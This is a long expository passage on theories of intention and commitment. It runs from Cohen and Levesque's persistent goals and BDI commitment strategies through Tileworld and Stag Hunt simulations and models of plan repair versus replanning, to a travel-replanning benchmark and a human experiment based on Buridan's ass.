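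How firm Ana's intention is depends on what *q* is. If *q* is the proposition that nobody has offered her anything much better than the train, she can accept the lift and is no longer a fanatic. If *q* is the proposition that the train still looks best to her, all things considered, her intention is exactly as stable as her reasons for it, and she is the agent Davidson described, whose intention is an interim report. The definition allows both agents and every degree of firmness between them, so it can express most views about stability without favouring any. Levesque and colleagues concede in a note that it would be better to give the agent a changing set of priorities and let it drop a goal that conflicts with a higher one.

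A reason can also involve another person. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, make one agent's intentions depend on beliefs about another's, which gives them a preliminary account of commitments between people. Ana might intend to take the train only as long as she believes that her sister intends to meet it. Levesque and colleagues argue that such paired intentions are too fragile for joint action. They imagine one driver leading another until the second knows his way home. If the leader realises that he does not know where the other man lives, he has to give up the goal, and nothing in his individual intention stops him from driving off without telling the other man.

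They therefore define a joint persistent goal. If one member of the team privately discovers that the goal is impossible or already achieved, she gets a new persistent goal of making that known to both members. Suppose Ana and her sister are jointly committed to having lunch, and Ana finds that she can't get there. She must give up the lunch but stay committed to telling her sister. Her sister can then rely on her even though the plan may fall through, which is much of what people want from a steady partner.

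### From a goal to an intention

A persistent goal is not necessarily an intention. Suppose that on Monday Ana believes Friday's sunrise has not happened yet. It happens later in every future she has chosen, and she will not drop this "goal" before Friday's dawn as long as she keeps expecting the sunrise. She meets all three conditions for a persistent goal, but she does not intend the sun to rise.

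Cohen and Levesque therefore define intending an action as having a persistent goal of having done it in a certain state of mind. In the 1990 article, as Creel restates it, the agent must have believed just beforehand that she was about to do the action. Levesque and colleagues require her to believe throughout that she is doing it. Suppose Ana intends to take the 9:00 train but boards it half asleep, thinking it is a later one. She has taken the 9:00 without doing what she intended. She need not go back and take it knowingly, however, because she intended to take it knowingly only in order to have taken it, and that reason lapses once she finds out that she has.

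The 1990 theory separately defines intending a result, as when Ana intends to be at her sister's by noon. She must be committed to bringing the result about by some sequence of actions, having believed beforehand that some sequence would work and not having ruled out the one she carries out. She does not need to know in advance which sequence it will be, so her plan can be partial. But if she had ruled out the coach and arrived on one by mistake, she would not have carried out her intention.

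### Foreseen side effects

Ana is sure that the early start will leave her tired, but she does not intend to be tired. This creates the side-effect problem for any logic that represents goals as sets of worlds. Since Ana expects to be tired if she takes the train, she is tired in every future she has chosen, so GOAL applies to her tiredness as much as to the journey.

Cohen and Levesque try to distinguish Ana's goal of making the journey from her goal of being tired by how persistent each is. Suppose Ana learns that the seats recline and stops expecting to be tired. She no longer has being tired as a goal, even though she doesn't believe that she is already tired or that she never will be, so it was not a persistent goal. The journey was a persistent goal because she would not have dropped it so easily.

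But suppose Ana reads nothing about the seats. Until she makes the journey, she feels fresh and expects it to tire her. Her tiredness now meets all three conditions, so the logic counts it as a persistent goal after all. Creel says that the definition solves the problem in many cases but not perfectly, and that Cohen and Levesque admit this. The trouble seems to be that tiredness is a side effect because Ana does nothing in order to get tired and would not look for another way if the train failed to tire her, not because she might change her mind. Bratman's marathon runner likewise gives no thought to how to wear down his sneakers.

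Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention), block the inference in another way. They treat intention as a basic attitude with its own set of worlds, instead of building it out of beliefs and goals. Each world is a tree with one past and many possible futures, and its branches represent the agent's choices. Each world the agent believes possible must have a goal world that is a part of it, with some branches removed, and each goal world must have an intention world that is a part of it in the same way. The reverse need not hold, so the agent may have goal and intention worlds that correspond to nothing she believes possible.

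In Rao and Georgeff's example, a patient intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt. She intends only what is true in all her intention worlds, so one extra world with a painless filling is enough to stop her from intending the pain. This gives the right answer every time, even if she never stops believing that fillings hurt. But the extra world is included to get that answer, and it doesn't explain how her attitude to the filling differs from her attitude to the pain. Her intentions also still include every logical truth, a fault that Rao and Georgeff say their logic shares with most others of its type.

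### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Because Rao and Georgeff treat intention as basic, they can vary how long it lasts. They define three commitment strategies, which differ in what has to happen before an agent may drop an intention. The table applies them to Ana's intention to take the 9:00.

| Commitment | Ana keeps the intention until | If the railway cancels the train | If her sister calls off the visit |
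|---|---|---|---|
| **Blind** | she believes she has taken the train | She keeps it | She keeps it |
| **Single-minded** | she believes she has taken it, or no longer believes she can | She drops it | She keeps it, and travels to see nobody |
| **Open-minded** | she believes she has taken it, or no longer has taking it as a goal | She drops it | She drops it, if the visit was her only reason for wanting to take the train |

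The open-minded Ana responds to the cancellation because Rao and Georgeff do not allow her to have a goal that she believes she can't achieve.

In a world where trains do not always run, blind commitment forces Ana into false beliefs. Under the same rules that link goals to beliefs, she can intend to take the train only while she believes that she can take it. If she must keep the intention until she believes she has travelled, she must also go on believing until then that the train is available, and she can never accept that the railway has cancelled it. Another axiom rules out keeping an intention for ever, so she will eventually believe that she took the train, a consequence that Rao and Georgeff prove as a theorem.

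Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent who is open-minded about her ends and single-minded about her means. This Ana may give up the visit, but while she still intends to go she will not reconsider taking the train. She seems more sensible than the other agents, but she would refuse a lift even if one passed her door. None of these strategies involves weighing what Ana might gain by reconsidering against the time and effort it would take. Rao and Georgeff present them as groundwork for an analysis of reconsideration, and do not claim that they cover every way a rational agent can be committed. How well the different kinds of agent perform has to be tested in simulations.

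### Singh's criticisms and some repairs

Cohen and Levesque proved a theorem that seems to connect commitment with success. They assume that nobody pursues an unachieved goal forever. Suppose an agent has a persistent goal that *p*, is never wrong when she believes *p*, and will not come to believe that *p* is impossible before she drops the goal. She must eventually drop it, and she can do so only when she believes that *p* is true. Since she is never wrong about that, *p* will be true.

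The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that this makes success far too easy. As Creel reports the example, Singh takes as his persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. Singh would recognise it if it happened, and he never concludes that it won't. It follows from the theory that Kohl will reach the summit, even if Singh does nothing and Kohl neither tries nor knows about the goal. Singh blames the assumption that goals do not last for ever, which Cohen and Levesque meant to rule out endless procrastination. The assumption guarantees that the goal will end, but it doesn't require the agent to act on it. Singh adds that the theory has no principle guaranteeing that someone who keeps attempting an action will eventually succeed.

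Rao and Georgeff notice a similar weakness in their own first theorems, which hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally. They then prove a result for a single-minded agent who does only what she intends and who, after each action, still believes what she had expected to believe. Such an agent will come to believe that she has achieved her aim, and if her beliefs are true, she will have achieved it. The result at least connects her success to what she does, but it assumes a world with almost no surprises, where commitment matters least.

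Singh's other objections concern everyday planning. An agent can have a persistent goal only if she believes that it is not yet true. Suppose Ana buys a ticket from a machine and wants to buy another straight away for the journey home. She believes that "Ana has just bought a ticket" is already true, so under this definition she can't intend to make it true. The definition also prevents an agent from having several intentions at once if she is unsure which she will carry out first. Ana could not intend both to buy a present and to collect her suitcase on Wednesday while leaving the order open. This is a problem for a theory inspired by Bratman, because one purpose of partial plans is to let agents leave the order open.

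Creel repairs the theory by having agents intend actions for the sake of particular results. Ana can intend to buy the second ticket because it will give her a way home, which the first did not. His own example is a farmer who plants alfalfa two seasons in a row, for a new yield each time. He also adds a weaker state that allows an agent who has not yet settled on a precise plan to have several intentions together, and he replaces the assumption behind the Kohl example with more limited ones. These changes deal with the particular cases, but Singh also argues more generally, in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, that a theory of commitment must relate it to the rationality of agents with limited resources, and that Cohen and Levesque's definition does not do this satisfactorily. Bratman's first argument for stability was that thinking uses resources, and the conditions for a persistent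 goal do not account for this.

### Intentions as a database

The theories so far specify when Ana may drop an intention, but not what should then happen to the rest of her plan. Cariani calls this the revision question, and classes work by van der Hoek and colleagues, Lorini and Herzig, and Icard and colleagues as addressing it. This work develops an analogy with belief revision. The standard theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. When someone accepts new information that contradicts her beliefs, AGM requires her to restore consistency while giving up as little as possible.

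In 2009 the computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed treating intention revision as a problem of managing a database. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) develops this proposal, storing each intention as a pair of an action and a time. A planner sends new intentions to the database, which keeps beliefs and intentions coherent. Adopting an intention also adds beliefs. In the article's example, once Bobby intends to buy food, he expects to be able to cook afterwards. If he gives up this intention, he must also give up that expectation, and perhaps further intentions that relied on it. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)* (2016) accordingly separates strong beliefs, which do not depend on the agent's plans, from weak beliefs, which depend on the plans succeeding.

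Suppose Ana's database contains these entries for Friday:

- (take a taxi to the station, 8:30)
- (take the train, 9:00)
- (meet her sister on the platform, 11:00)
- (have lunch with her sister, 13:00)

Her strong beliefs include the timetable, which lists another train at 10:30, arriving at 12:30. Her weak beliefs include that she will be in her sister's town at 11:00. On Thursday she learns that the railway has cancelled the 9:00. She adds this to her strong beliefs and removes the belief that the train will run. She can no longer carry out the second intention, so she drops it, along with the weak belief that she will be there by 11:00. That makes the meeting on the platform impossible too. She can keep the intention to have lunch, because the 10:30 would still get her there in time. The planner now has to find another way to get her to lunch, and can add (take the train, 10:30).

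The taxi stays as well. Ana can still ride to the station at 8:30 and wait two hours, so the database is consistent. But she ordered the taxi only to catch the 9:00, and a list of actions and times doesn't include that reason. If she had held the intention relative to its reason, as Levesque and colleagues propose, she could drop it once the reason lapsed. Sound revision seems to require both checking that the remaining intentions are feasible together and recording what each one is for.

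Often the new belief does not determine which intention should be dropped. Suppose Ana discovers that her 100 euros will cover only two of the ticket, the present and dinner. Consistency requires her to drop at least one, and the principle of giving up as little as possible limits her to one, but she needs a ranking of her intentions to choose which. The 2016 paper aims for a representation theorem, which in this field is typically a proof that the methods of revision obeying certain rules are exactly those that follow a suitable ranking. The theorem does not supply the ranking, so Ana still has to decide whether the present matters more than dinner.

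New beliefs can force intentions out of the database, but *Intention as Commitment toward Time* stipulates that the agent must make room for a new intention without revising her beliefs. Ana can't use her decision to see the dentist as a reason to believe that the journey is short. The article also assumes that the agent has already committed to the new intention when it reaches the database, so she has to drop older intentions that conflict with it. This looks like the reverse of Bratman's filter, in which existing plans keep out incompatible options. The two can work together if the planner does the filtering first, but then most of an intention's resistance to reconsideration comes from the planner. The database only requires that Ana abandon no more than necessary once she has changed her mind.

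### From a specification to a system

A logic can show that a set of conditions on an agent is coherent, by describing a model in which they all hold, and it can show what follows from them. Singh arrived at the example of Kohl on Everest by working out consequences, without building or observing any agent. But a proof about what a persistent goal is does not show that any actual program or person has one. Creel notes that possible worlds have no agreed counterpart in a computer's architecture, so an engineer can't inspect a program to find its goal worlds.

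An observer also cannot identify a persistent goal from an agent's conduct alone, because Cohen and Levesque's third condition is about the actual future. If Ana abandons the train on Friday on a whim, she did not have a persistent goal on Monday, however determined she seemed. If she would have abandoned it for the first friend who offered her a lift, but nobody did, she counts as having had one. Rao and Georgeff remove this element of luck by requiring the intention to last on every branch of the future. That is closer to what people mean by commitment, but it is harder to check, since an observer sees only the branch that happens. Asking the agent may not help because, as Creel points out, an agent need not be aware of the third condition and so can be mistaken about its own commitments.

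Designers have nevertheless found these theories useful. Creel cites an industrial robotics application by Nicholas Jennings and STEAM, Milind Tambe's architecture for teams of agents, both of which drew on a theory of joint intention based on Cohen and Levesque's logic. The Procedural Reasoning System, which has a BDI design, was first used for fault detection on the Space Shuttle. Such systems can work well without satisfying every axiom.

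## Simulated agents that keep or drop their plans

Agents in these logics reason without using any time, but a real machine that kept reconsidering its plans would have little time left for anything else. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), by Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack, presents a design for an agent that has limited time to reason. Researchers have since put agents of this general kind into small simulated worlds and measured how their performance changes with how firmly they keep to their plans.

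### A filter with an override

The design soon became known as IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. As Cariani describes it, an IRMA agent stores its beliefs, desires and intentions (organised into plans), along with a library of known plans. A means-end reasoner generates options for carrying out the agent's plans, Bratman's filter of admissibility removes options that conflict with those plans, and deliberation chooses among the rest.

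If Ana worked this way, the filter would by default remove her friend's offer of a lift. The filter override could restore it as an option, though she might still choose the train after deliberating.

This arrangement saves time only if the override takes much less time than deliberation. Suppose Ana gets a hundred such offers in a year, and deliberating about one takes her 3 minutes. A quick check takes 10 seconds and passes ten of the offers on for deliberation. She then spends about 17 minutes checking and 30 minutes deliberating, instead of 300 minutes deliberating about every offer. If each check also took 3 minutes, she would spend 330 minutes, which is more than if she skipped the checks. A quick check will make mistakes, but Cariani points out that a check that never made any would make deliberation unnecessary.

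Bratman, Israel and Pollack did not specify what should trigger the override, so anyone who wanted to run the design on a computer had to decide that.

### Choosing holes in the Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, tested a version of the design in a simulated world. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a square grid and pushes tiles into holes. Each hole is one or more adjacent cells and has a score, which the agent earns by covering every cell. Obstacles block the agent and the tiles, and new holes keep appearing in unpredictable places. The grid is an abstract version of an office in which a robot delivers messages.

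The agent first deliberates about which hole to fill. It can simply pick the one with the highest score, or it can calculate what Pollack and Ringuette call a likely value. To do this, it divides the hole's score by the distance from the agent to the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs. Having chosen a hole, it ignores the others unless the override lets one through. The override reopens deliberation if

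score of the new hole − score of the current hole > *v*,

where *v* is a number that the designer sets. A high *v* makes the agent hard to distract. If *v* is minus infinity, every new hole gets through.

Suppose *v* is 3 and the agent is heading for a one-cell hole worth 6 points. The hole is two steps away and its tile is one step from it, so its likely value is 6 / (2 + 2 × 1) = 1.5. Then a hole worth 10 points opens eight steps away, with a tile three steps from it. The new hole is worth 4 points more than the first, which exceeds *v*, so the agent deliberates. The new hole's likely value is only 10 / (8 + 2 × 3), or about 0.7, so the agent stays with the first. It has wasted a little time reconsidering a plan it did not change.

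If the new hole is worth only 8 points, the agent ignores it, because the difference is 2. But if that hole is one step away, with a tile right beside it, its likely value is 8 / (1 + 2 × 1), or about 2.7, and the agent would have switched if it had thought about it. Lowering *v* to 1 would make the agent consider this hole, but would also lead to more useless deliberation elsewhere. Bratman's habits of reconsideration involve the same trade-off, but in the simulation a designer can adjust it by changing one number.

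Calculating the likely value takes only a few additions and a division, so the filter can save little computation in this example. It would save more if the agent had to search for a route around obstacles before comparing two holes.

### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a variant of the Tileworld and replaced the override with a clock. Their cautious agent deliberates again at every tick. Their bold agent does so only once it has finished what it is doing, and agents in between deliberate after a fixed number of ticks. Cariani would rather call the bold agent stubborn, since changing one's plans can take boldness too. Kinny and Georgeff measured effectiveness as the share of available points an agent scored, and they varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

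Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, where cautious agents wasted time on deliberation that changed nothing. Cautious agents did best in worlds that changed very fast.

A small calculation shows why the cost of planning matters as well. Suppose every hole is ten steps away, a step takes one tick, and a hole has a fixed chance of vanishing at each tick. A bold agent deliberates once and walks to the hole, and finds out only on arrival if it has gone. A cautious agent deliberates before every step, so it notices at once and turns to another hole. A third agent, which could be called responsive, also notices at once when its hole vanishes, but otherwise doesn't deliberate on the way. These are the numbers of holes that each would fill on average in 1,000 ticks:

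| One deliberation takes | Chance of a hole vanishing per tick | Bold | Cautious | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 tick | 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 90 | 98 |
| 0.1 tick | 1 in 5 | 10 | 19 | 23 |
| 1 tick | 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 49 | 90 |
| 1 tick | 1 in 5 | 8 | 2 | 19 |

When deliberation is quick, the bold agent does better in the slow world and the cautious agent does better in the fast one, as in Kinny and Georgeff's experiments. When deliberation takes as long as a step, the cautious agent does worse even in the fast world, because most holes vanish while it is thinking. The calculation slightly understates the cautious agent's performance, since in the Tileworld a nearer hole may open along the way and only an agent that stops to reconsider will notice it.

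The responsive agent does at least as well as both of the others in every row. It keeps its plan by default and drops it when the plan becomes impossible, which is roughly what Bratman asks of Ana when the railway cancels her train. The bold agent's poor results in fast worlds are therefore evidence against ignoring that one's goal has disappeared, but only weak evidence against commitment as philosophers understand it. Cariani similarly expects a good override to beat any time-based policy, because whether to reconsider should depend on what has changed, not on how much time has passed.

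### Deciding whether to deliberate

A bold agent stays bold even if its world starts changing faster, because its designer fixed the policy in advance. Martijn Schut, Michael Wooldridge and colleagues wanted an agent to choose when to deliberate while it was running. They treated deliberation as another action whose value the agent can compare with that of carrying on. Like Bratman's argument from the time and effort that thinking takes, this approach requires a quick and easy way to estimate the gain from deliberating.

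For the Tileworld, Schut, Wooldridge and colleagues proposed some very rough estimates. According to Cariani, one of their two models compares the agent's distance from the hole it is heading for with this ratio:

average distance from the agent to any place on the grid / estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated.

The agent carries on if the ratio is larger than its distance from the hole, and deliberates otherwise. Suppose it has four steps to go and the average distance is six. It carries on if it thinks one new hole has opened, because the ratio is 6, but deliberates if it thinks three have opened, because the ratio is then 2. This makes some sense, since having more new holes makes it more likely that one of them is close.

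Cariani doubts that these quantities are good estimates of what they stand for. They ignore how much the holes are worth and where the new ones are, so three worthless holes in a far corner can interrupt an agent that is four steps from a large score. An agent near the edge of the grid is also more likely to keep its plan than one in the middle, simply because it is farther from everything on average. Crude estimates might still work well on average, and a simulation can establish this for one kind of grid, but a designer would need new estimates for each new task.

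Cariani also objects to calling this metareasoning (reasoning about one's own reasoning), because the agent only compares two facts about its surroundings. If that is enough, every agent that reconsiders engages in metareasoning, and the label explains nothing. The other model, by Schut, Wooldridge and colleagues, applies a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for making a series of decisions under uncertainty, to the Tileworld. Cariani has similar doubts about how they apply it.

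### Cariani's cheap comparisons

Pollack and Ringuette's rule takes little computation, but it compares holes only by their points. Cariani objects that points are not always what matters. Suppose an agent has 17 points and wants to reach 20 as soon as possible. It is heading for a hole worth 6 points, ten steps away, when a hole worth 3 points opens right beside it. The nearer hole would get it to 20 almost at once, but that hole's score is lower, so with any positive *v* the agent walks past it.

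An obvious repair is to compare how desirable the two options are overall, taking account of points, distance, tiles and the agent's wider aims. The serious problem is that working out overall desirability is what deliberation does, so the override would take almost as much effort as the deliberation it is supposed to avoid. The threshold would also have to be relative to a scale, just as the size of a ten-degree difference depends on whether the unit is Celsius or Fahrenheit, but Cariani thinks that problem is easy to fix.

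His own proposal is to break desirability into the features that determine it and use only those the agent can know with little or no effort, which he calls known determinants. The override reopens deliberation if the new option beats the current one by a large enough margin on at least one of these determinants, with a separate threshold for each.

Suppose price and arrival time are the features Ana knows without investigating, with thresholds of 20 euros and 45 minutes. A coach that costs 10 euros less than the train and arrives half an hour later does not pass the check. The friend's lift does, because it is free and her ticket costs 40 euros. The check ignores the car's comfort, which may matter a great deal to her, because she would have to find out about it. If she compared price alone, she would be using the equivalent of Pollack and Ringuette's rule, which Cariani counts as a special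 case of his.

The new option must also be an alternative to something Ana has already decided on. A lift is an alternative to the train because both would get her to her sister's. A concert next month concerns something her plan leaves open, so it does not trigger the override, and she will consider it in the ordinary way when it becomes relevant.

Cariani suggests that the agent might deliberate in some more complicated way than calculating desirability from these features, and keep a rough model of its own preferences just for the override. He takes the idea from explainable AI, where engineers sometimes add a simple program that approximates how an opaque one reaches its results.

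The proposal would still miss some good options. A bus that was 15 euros cheaper and half an hour quicker than the train would fall below both of Ana's thresholds, though the two advantages together might well persuade her. It would also let through some clearly bad ones, such as a free lift from a stranger who has been drinking. Any override will make some mistakes of both kinds, so it should be judged by how often they occur and how much harm they do. Cariani works through an example in the Tileworld and calls for simulations comparing his rule with the others, but he has not run them. Someone would also have to set the thresholds, and if options are compared on enough features, almost any new one will be much better in some respect.

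### When other agents are watching

A Tileworld agent is alone, so it can gain from commitment only by saving time. Bratman also argued that people can plan around someone who is steady. In *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Huang, Ling and colleagues simulate a situation closer to the one he describes. Their agents play a version of the Stag Hunt, a game in which each player can catch a hare alone or join others to hunt a stag, which is worth more but can be caught only if enough players take part.

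In the basic set-up, twenty agents share a grid with three stags and twenty hares, and each agent can hunt only one animal per round. Agents move in one of two modes. In rational mode, an agent at every step watches how the others move, infers which animals they are after, simulates fifteen ways the round might go, and heads for the animal with the best average result. In willed mode, it has a target and moves closer to it at each step, regardless of what the others do.

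When two hunters were enough to catch a stag, adding committed agents, which pursued a stag to the end, lowered the group's payoff because rational agents could catch one without them. When it took three or four hunters, a few committed agents raised the payoff, but too many lowered it. With five or six, every added committed agent raised it, and with seven or more, they made no difference until they reached a critical mass. Short rounds required more committed agents because rational agents need time to see where the others are going.

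Huang and colleagues give a simple explanation that applies to very large groups. Suppose hunting stags yields more than hunting hares once 40 per cent of the group hunts stags. If 45 per cent will hunt stags whatever happens, everyone else does best by joining them. If only 20 per cent will, the others may go back to hunting hares, although the group now needs less luck to get past 40 per cent.

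In these experiments, Huang and colleagues assigned the targets themselves. In another, with four hunters needed, the agents chose their own targets in rational mode and then pursued them in willed mode, replanning more or less often. The average group payoffs, on a normalised scale and with margins of error between about 0.02 and 0.03, were:

| The agent plans | Stag reward of 10 | Stag reward of 50 |
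|---|---|---|
| At every step | 0.607 | 0.716 |
| At every second step | 0.577 | 0.700 |
| At every fifth step | 0.521 | 0.687 |
| At every tenth step | 0.505 | 0.724 |
| Once, at the start | 0.510 | 0.782 |

With the high reward, the agents that planned once and never replanned did best. Huang and colleagues conclude that when much is at stake and the outcome is uncertain, it is often best to decide wisely once and then refuse to reconsider, and they connect this with McClennen's resolute choice. With the low reward, however, the agents that replanned at every step did best. Even with the high reward, replanning every second or fifth step was no better than replanning at every step, so performance did not improve steadily as agents replanned less often.

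Planning uses up none of an agent's moves in this game, so the advantage of planning once can't come from saved time, as it does in the Tileworld. Huang and colleagues give two other explanations: a committed agent is predictable, so others can gather around its target, and constant replanning makes agents oversensitive to random noise. An agent that bases each decision on fifteen simulated rounds, for example, will sometimes abandon a stag because those fifteen happened to go badly. If agents that replanned at every step with thousands of simulations did as well as those that planned once, noise would be the better explanation, but predictability would look more likely if the gap remained.

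Huang and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find the best mixture of agents. The best groups usually combined firm agents with flexible ones, but the firmest members usually earned less than the most flexible. Similarly, Ana's sister may benefit more from Ana's reliability than Ana does.

### Repair, replan or abandon

In the simulations so far, the agent chooses whether to reconsider its plan. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, starts from a plan that has already broken down, for example because a booked flight was cancelled or a program the agent relied on stopped responding. The agent can repair the plan and keep the parts that still work, make a new plan from scratch, or give up the goal.

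Tewari measures damage by its depth, *d*, the fraction of the remaining actions that either no longer work or depend on one that doesn't. Repair costs more the greater the depth, and the repaired plan falls further short of the best new plan. Replanning costs the same however deep the damage is, but usually changes more of the plan. Tewari puts a price on each change, because other people or programs may have made arrangements around the old plan. If *n* is the number of actions and σ (sigma) is this price, the agent loses

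- by repairing: repair cost + loss of quality + σ × *n* × changes per action
- by replanning: replanning cost + σ × *n* × changes per action.

Suppose Ana has ten actions left in her plan for Friday. Replanning takes 2 units of effort and makes 0.6 units of change per remaining action. Repair takes 3*d* units of effort, loses 2*d* in quality, and makes 0.4*d* units of change per remaining action. If each unit of change is weighted by σ, the total penalty is 3*d* + 2*d* + 4σ*d* for repair and 2 + 6σ for replanning. Ana should repair the plan as long as the total for repair is smaller.

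If nobody minds changes, σ is 0 and she should repair when 5*d* is less than 2, or when the depth is below 0.40. If σ is 0.2, she should repair when 5.8*d* is less than 3.2, which raises the threshold to about 0.55. With half her plan damaged, she would replan in the first case and repair in the second. When σ is 1.5 or more, replanning is never better than repair, however deep the damage.

Now suppose that replanning becomes free. Its cost of 2 disappears, and the thresholds fall:

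| | No price on change | Price of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Replanning costs 2** | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| **Replanning is free** | 0 | 0.21 |

If replanning takes no effort and changing plans carries no penalty, Ana should make a new plan whenever anything goes wrong. With a penalty of 0.2, she would still repair minor damage to her plan. Tewari concludes that as language models make planning easier, the burden that changes place on others becomes the only reason for an agent to keep its plan. This is a precise version of the argument from coordination, and it depends on repairs still taking some effort. If small repairs are effortless too, Tewari notes, an agent may go on making them even when nobody minds changes.

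Ana may also do best to give up the visit. Suppose the visit is worth 10 to her and an evening on the phone with her sister is worth 8. At a penalty of 0.2, a new plan leaves her with 6.8, which is less than 8, so she should never replan. She should repair the plan if the depth is below about 0.34 and otherwise stay at home.

The depth depends on how the plan's actions depend on one another. If Ana's ten actions form a single chain, each depending on the one before, a failure at the first step affects all ten and a failure at the last affects one. With the threshold at 0.40, she should replan after a failure at any of the first six steps, repair after one at the last three, and could do either at the seventh. If the same actions form two separate chains of five, she should replan only after a failure at the start of a chain. Plans with independent parts are therefore easier to keep. But this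 count assumes that nothing can replace the failed action. If another train leaves at 9:00 and arrives at the same time, Ana's later plans are not damaged.

Tewari also asks when it is worth finding out how deep the damage is. Suppose the price is 0.2 and Ana thinks the depth is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. If she repairs without looking, she loses 2.9 on average. Looking first lets her repair if the depth is 0.3 and replan if it is 0.7, which reduces her average loss to 2.47, so looking is worth up to 0.43 units. If the depth were either 0.6 or 0.8, she would replan in both cases, so looking would not help.

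When trouble recurs and every revision carries a penalty, the best policy is to tolerate some deterioration. An agent will then keep a plan that it would never choose if it were starting afresh and could change without penalty. Tewari calls this commitment hysteresis. He also assumes that each repair makes a plan clumsier, so an agent that keeps patching its plan will eventually do better to rebuild it, provided the penalty for clumsiness becomes large enough.

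The paper is theoretical. Tewari used a separate program to check his results on thousands of randomly generated cases. This is evidence that the mathematics is right, but not that any deployed agent behaves this way or would benefit from doing so. He works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the themes he discusses.

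Tewari's agent also lacks the tendency of Bratman's planner to leave settled questions alone. It compares its options again at every disturbance, and keeps its plan when changing would be worse. What Tewari calls commitment is therefore a response to switching costs, whose size the designer chooses by setting σ.

### Broken travel plans

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), cited by Tewari, compares three ways of revising an itinerary when a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. It uses 500 cases with one disruption and 200 with two or three at once. In 125 of the single-disruption cases, no acceptable itinerary remained, and the right answer was to say so.

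One program, LLM–Z3, replans from scratch. A language model extracts the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver finds an itinerary that meets them. IPyHOPPER, which uses no language model, treats the itinerary as a hierarchy of tasks. It replaces a part that contains the broken action, and moves up to a larger part if that fails. In the third program, adapted from a system called iTIMO, a language model edits the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model, the results were:

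| | Solved, one disruption | Itinerary kept | Solved, several disruptions | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLM–Z3** | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| **IPyHOPPER** | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| **iTIMO adapter** | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

"Solved" includes correctly reporting that nothing could be done, and "kept" covers only successful revisions. On single disruptions, the first two programs differ by one case out of 500, so neither is better at finding a solution. But replanning made between six and seven changes on average, while IPyHOPPER made one. The difference is not due to the programs solving different cases, because on the 346 single-disruption cases that both repaired, replanning averaged 6.8 changes and IPyHOPPER averaged 1.0.

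With several disruptions, LLM–Z3 solved the most cases when it used Gemini, but it solved fewer than IPyHOPPER when it used either of two other language models. IPyHOPPER usually finished in about two seconds, though it reached the five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 cases. The iTIMO adapter made few changes but used about 68,000 tokens (units of text processed by a language model) per case, compared with about 1,600 for LLM–Z3, so making few changes did not mean doing little computation.

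Tewari reads these results as support for his model, because replanning does better only when the damage is deep and the replanner is good. But the fit is loose, since he placed the results on his diagram by judgement and estimated none of his quantities from them. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the groups with more disruptions used different itineraries, so the number of disruptions may not be what made them harder. IPyHOPPER's successful repairs of single disruptions needed only one change each, so substitutes were apparently easy to find and the damage seems to have spread little in those cases, regardless of the dependencies between flights and visits.

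The benchmark tests what an agent does once its plan has failed. No traveller in it gets a better offer while the plan still works, as Ana does from her friend with the free seat. The 125 impossible cases test whether a program can recognise that it should give up, as even a single-minded agent must. IPyHOPPER recognised all of them, while LLM–Z3 recognised only 85 when it used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

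LLM–Z3 kept 65 per cent of the itinerary after a single disruption, even though it doesn't use the old plan to make the new one. It often makes the same choices again because the traveller's requirements are the same and most of the same flights and hotels are still available. An observer who saw only the two itineraries might mistake this for moderate commitment. The other programs kept more because their designers built them to start from the old plan and leave the undamaged parts alone.

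Designers chose Pollack and Ringuette's margin *v*, the bold agent's refusal to deliberate, and the willed agents' indifference to what the others were doing. Their simulations can show that such firmness helps when deliberation is slow compared with changes in the world, or when other agents need someone to gather around. Because the firmness was built in, the simulations can't show whether an agent would develop it on its own.

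## Experiments on people

People are not programmed to keep to their plans, so experiments can test whether they settle on goals and keep them without being told to. The test needs a situation in which keeping the goal is no longer the best choice. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, built such situations into a simple computer game based on Buridan's ass.

The player uses the arrow keys to move a hungry figure around a grid of 15 by 15 cells with two restaurants, equally good and equally far away. Cheng and colleagues told players to reach either restaurant as soon as possible and in as few steps as possible, and promised a small bonus for doing so. They never mentioned intention or commitment. They designed the game so that commitment would make players do worse, because then any commitment players showed could not be explained by an effort to follow the instructions.

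For comparison, they ran a reward maximiser on the same maps. This program, a Markov decision process, favours the step with the highest expected future reward, with some random noise to imitate human slips. It heads for the nearer restaurant, or chooses at random if both are equally near, but it never adopts either one as its goal.

### A push towards the other restaurant

Fifty students at Zhejiang University played ten rounds. They knew that each step had a 10 per cent chance of a "drift", which would move the figure to a neighbouring cell other than the one they had chosen. The drifts in the first nine rounds were random, but Cheng and colleagues planned the one in the tenth. It came when the player first stepped towards one restaurant and away from the other, and it pushed the figure the opposite way. For example, if a player five steps from each restaurant pressed the left arrow, the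 figure would land one cell to the right, six steps from the left restaurant and four from the right one.

Thirty-five of the fifty players (70 per cent) still went to the restaurant they had first turned towards, although it was now two steps farther than the other. None of fifty simulated reward maximisers did. In a questionnaire afterwards, no player reported noticing anything unusual about the last round.

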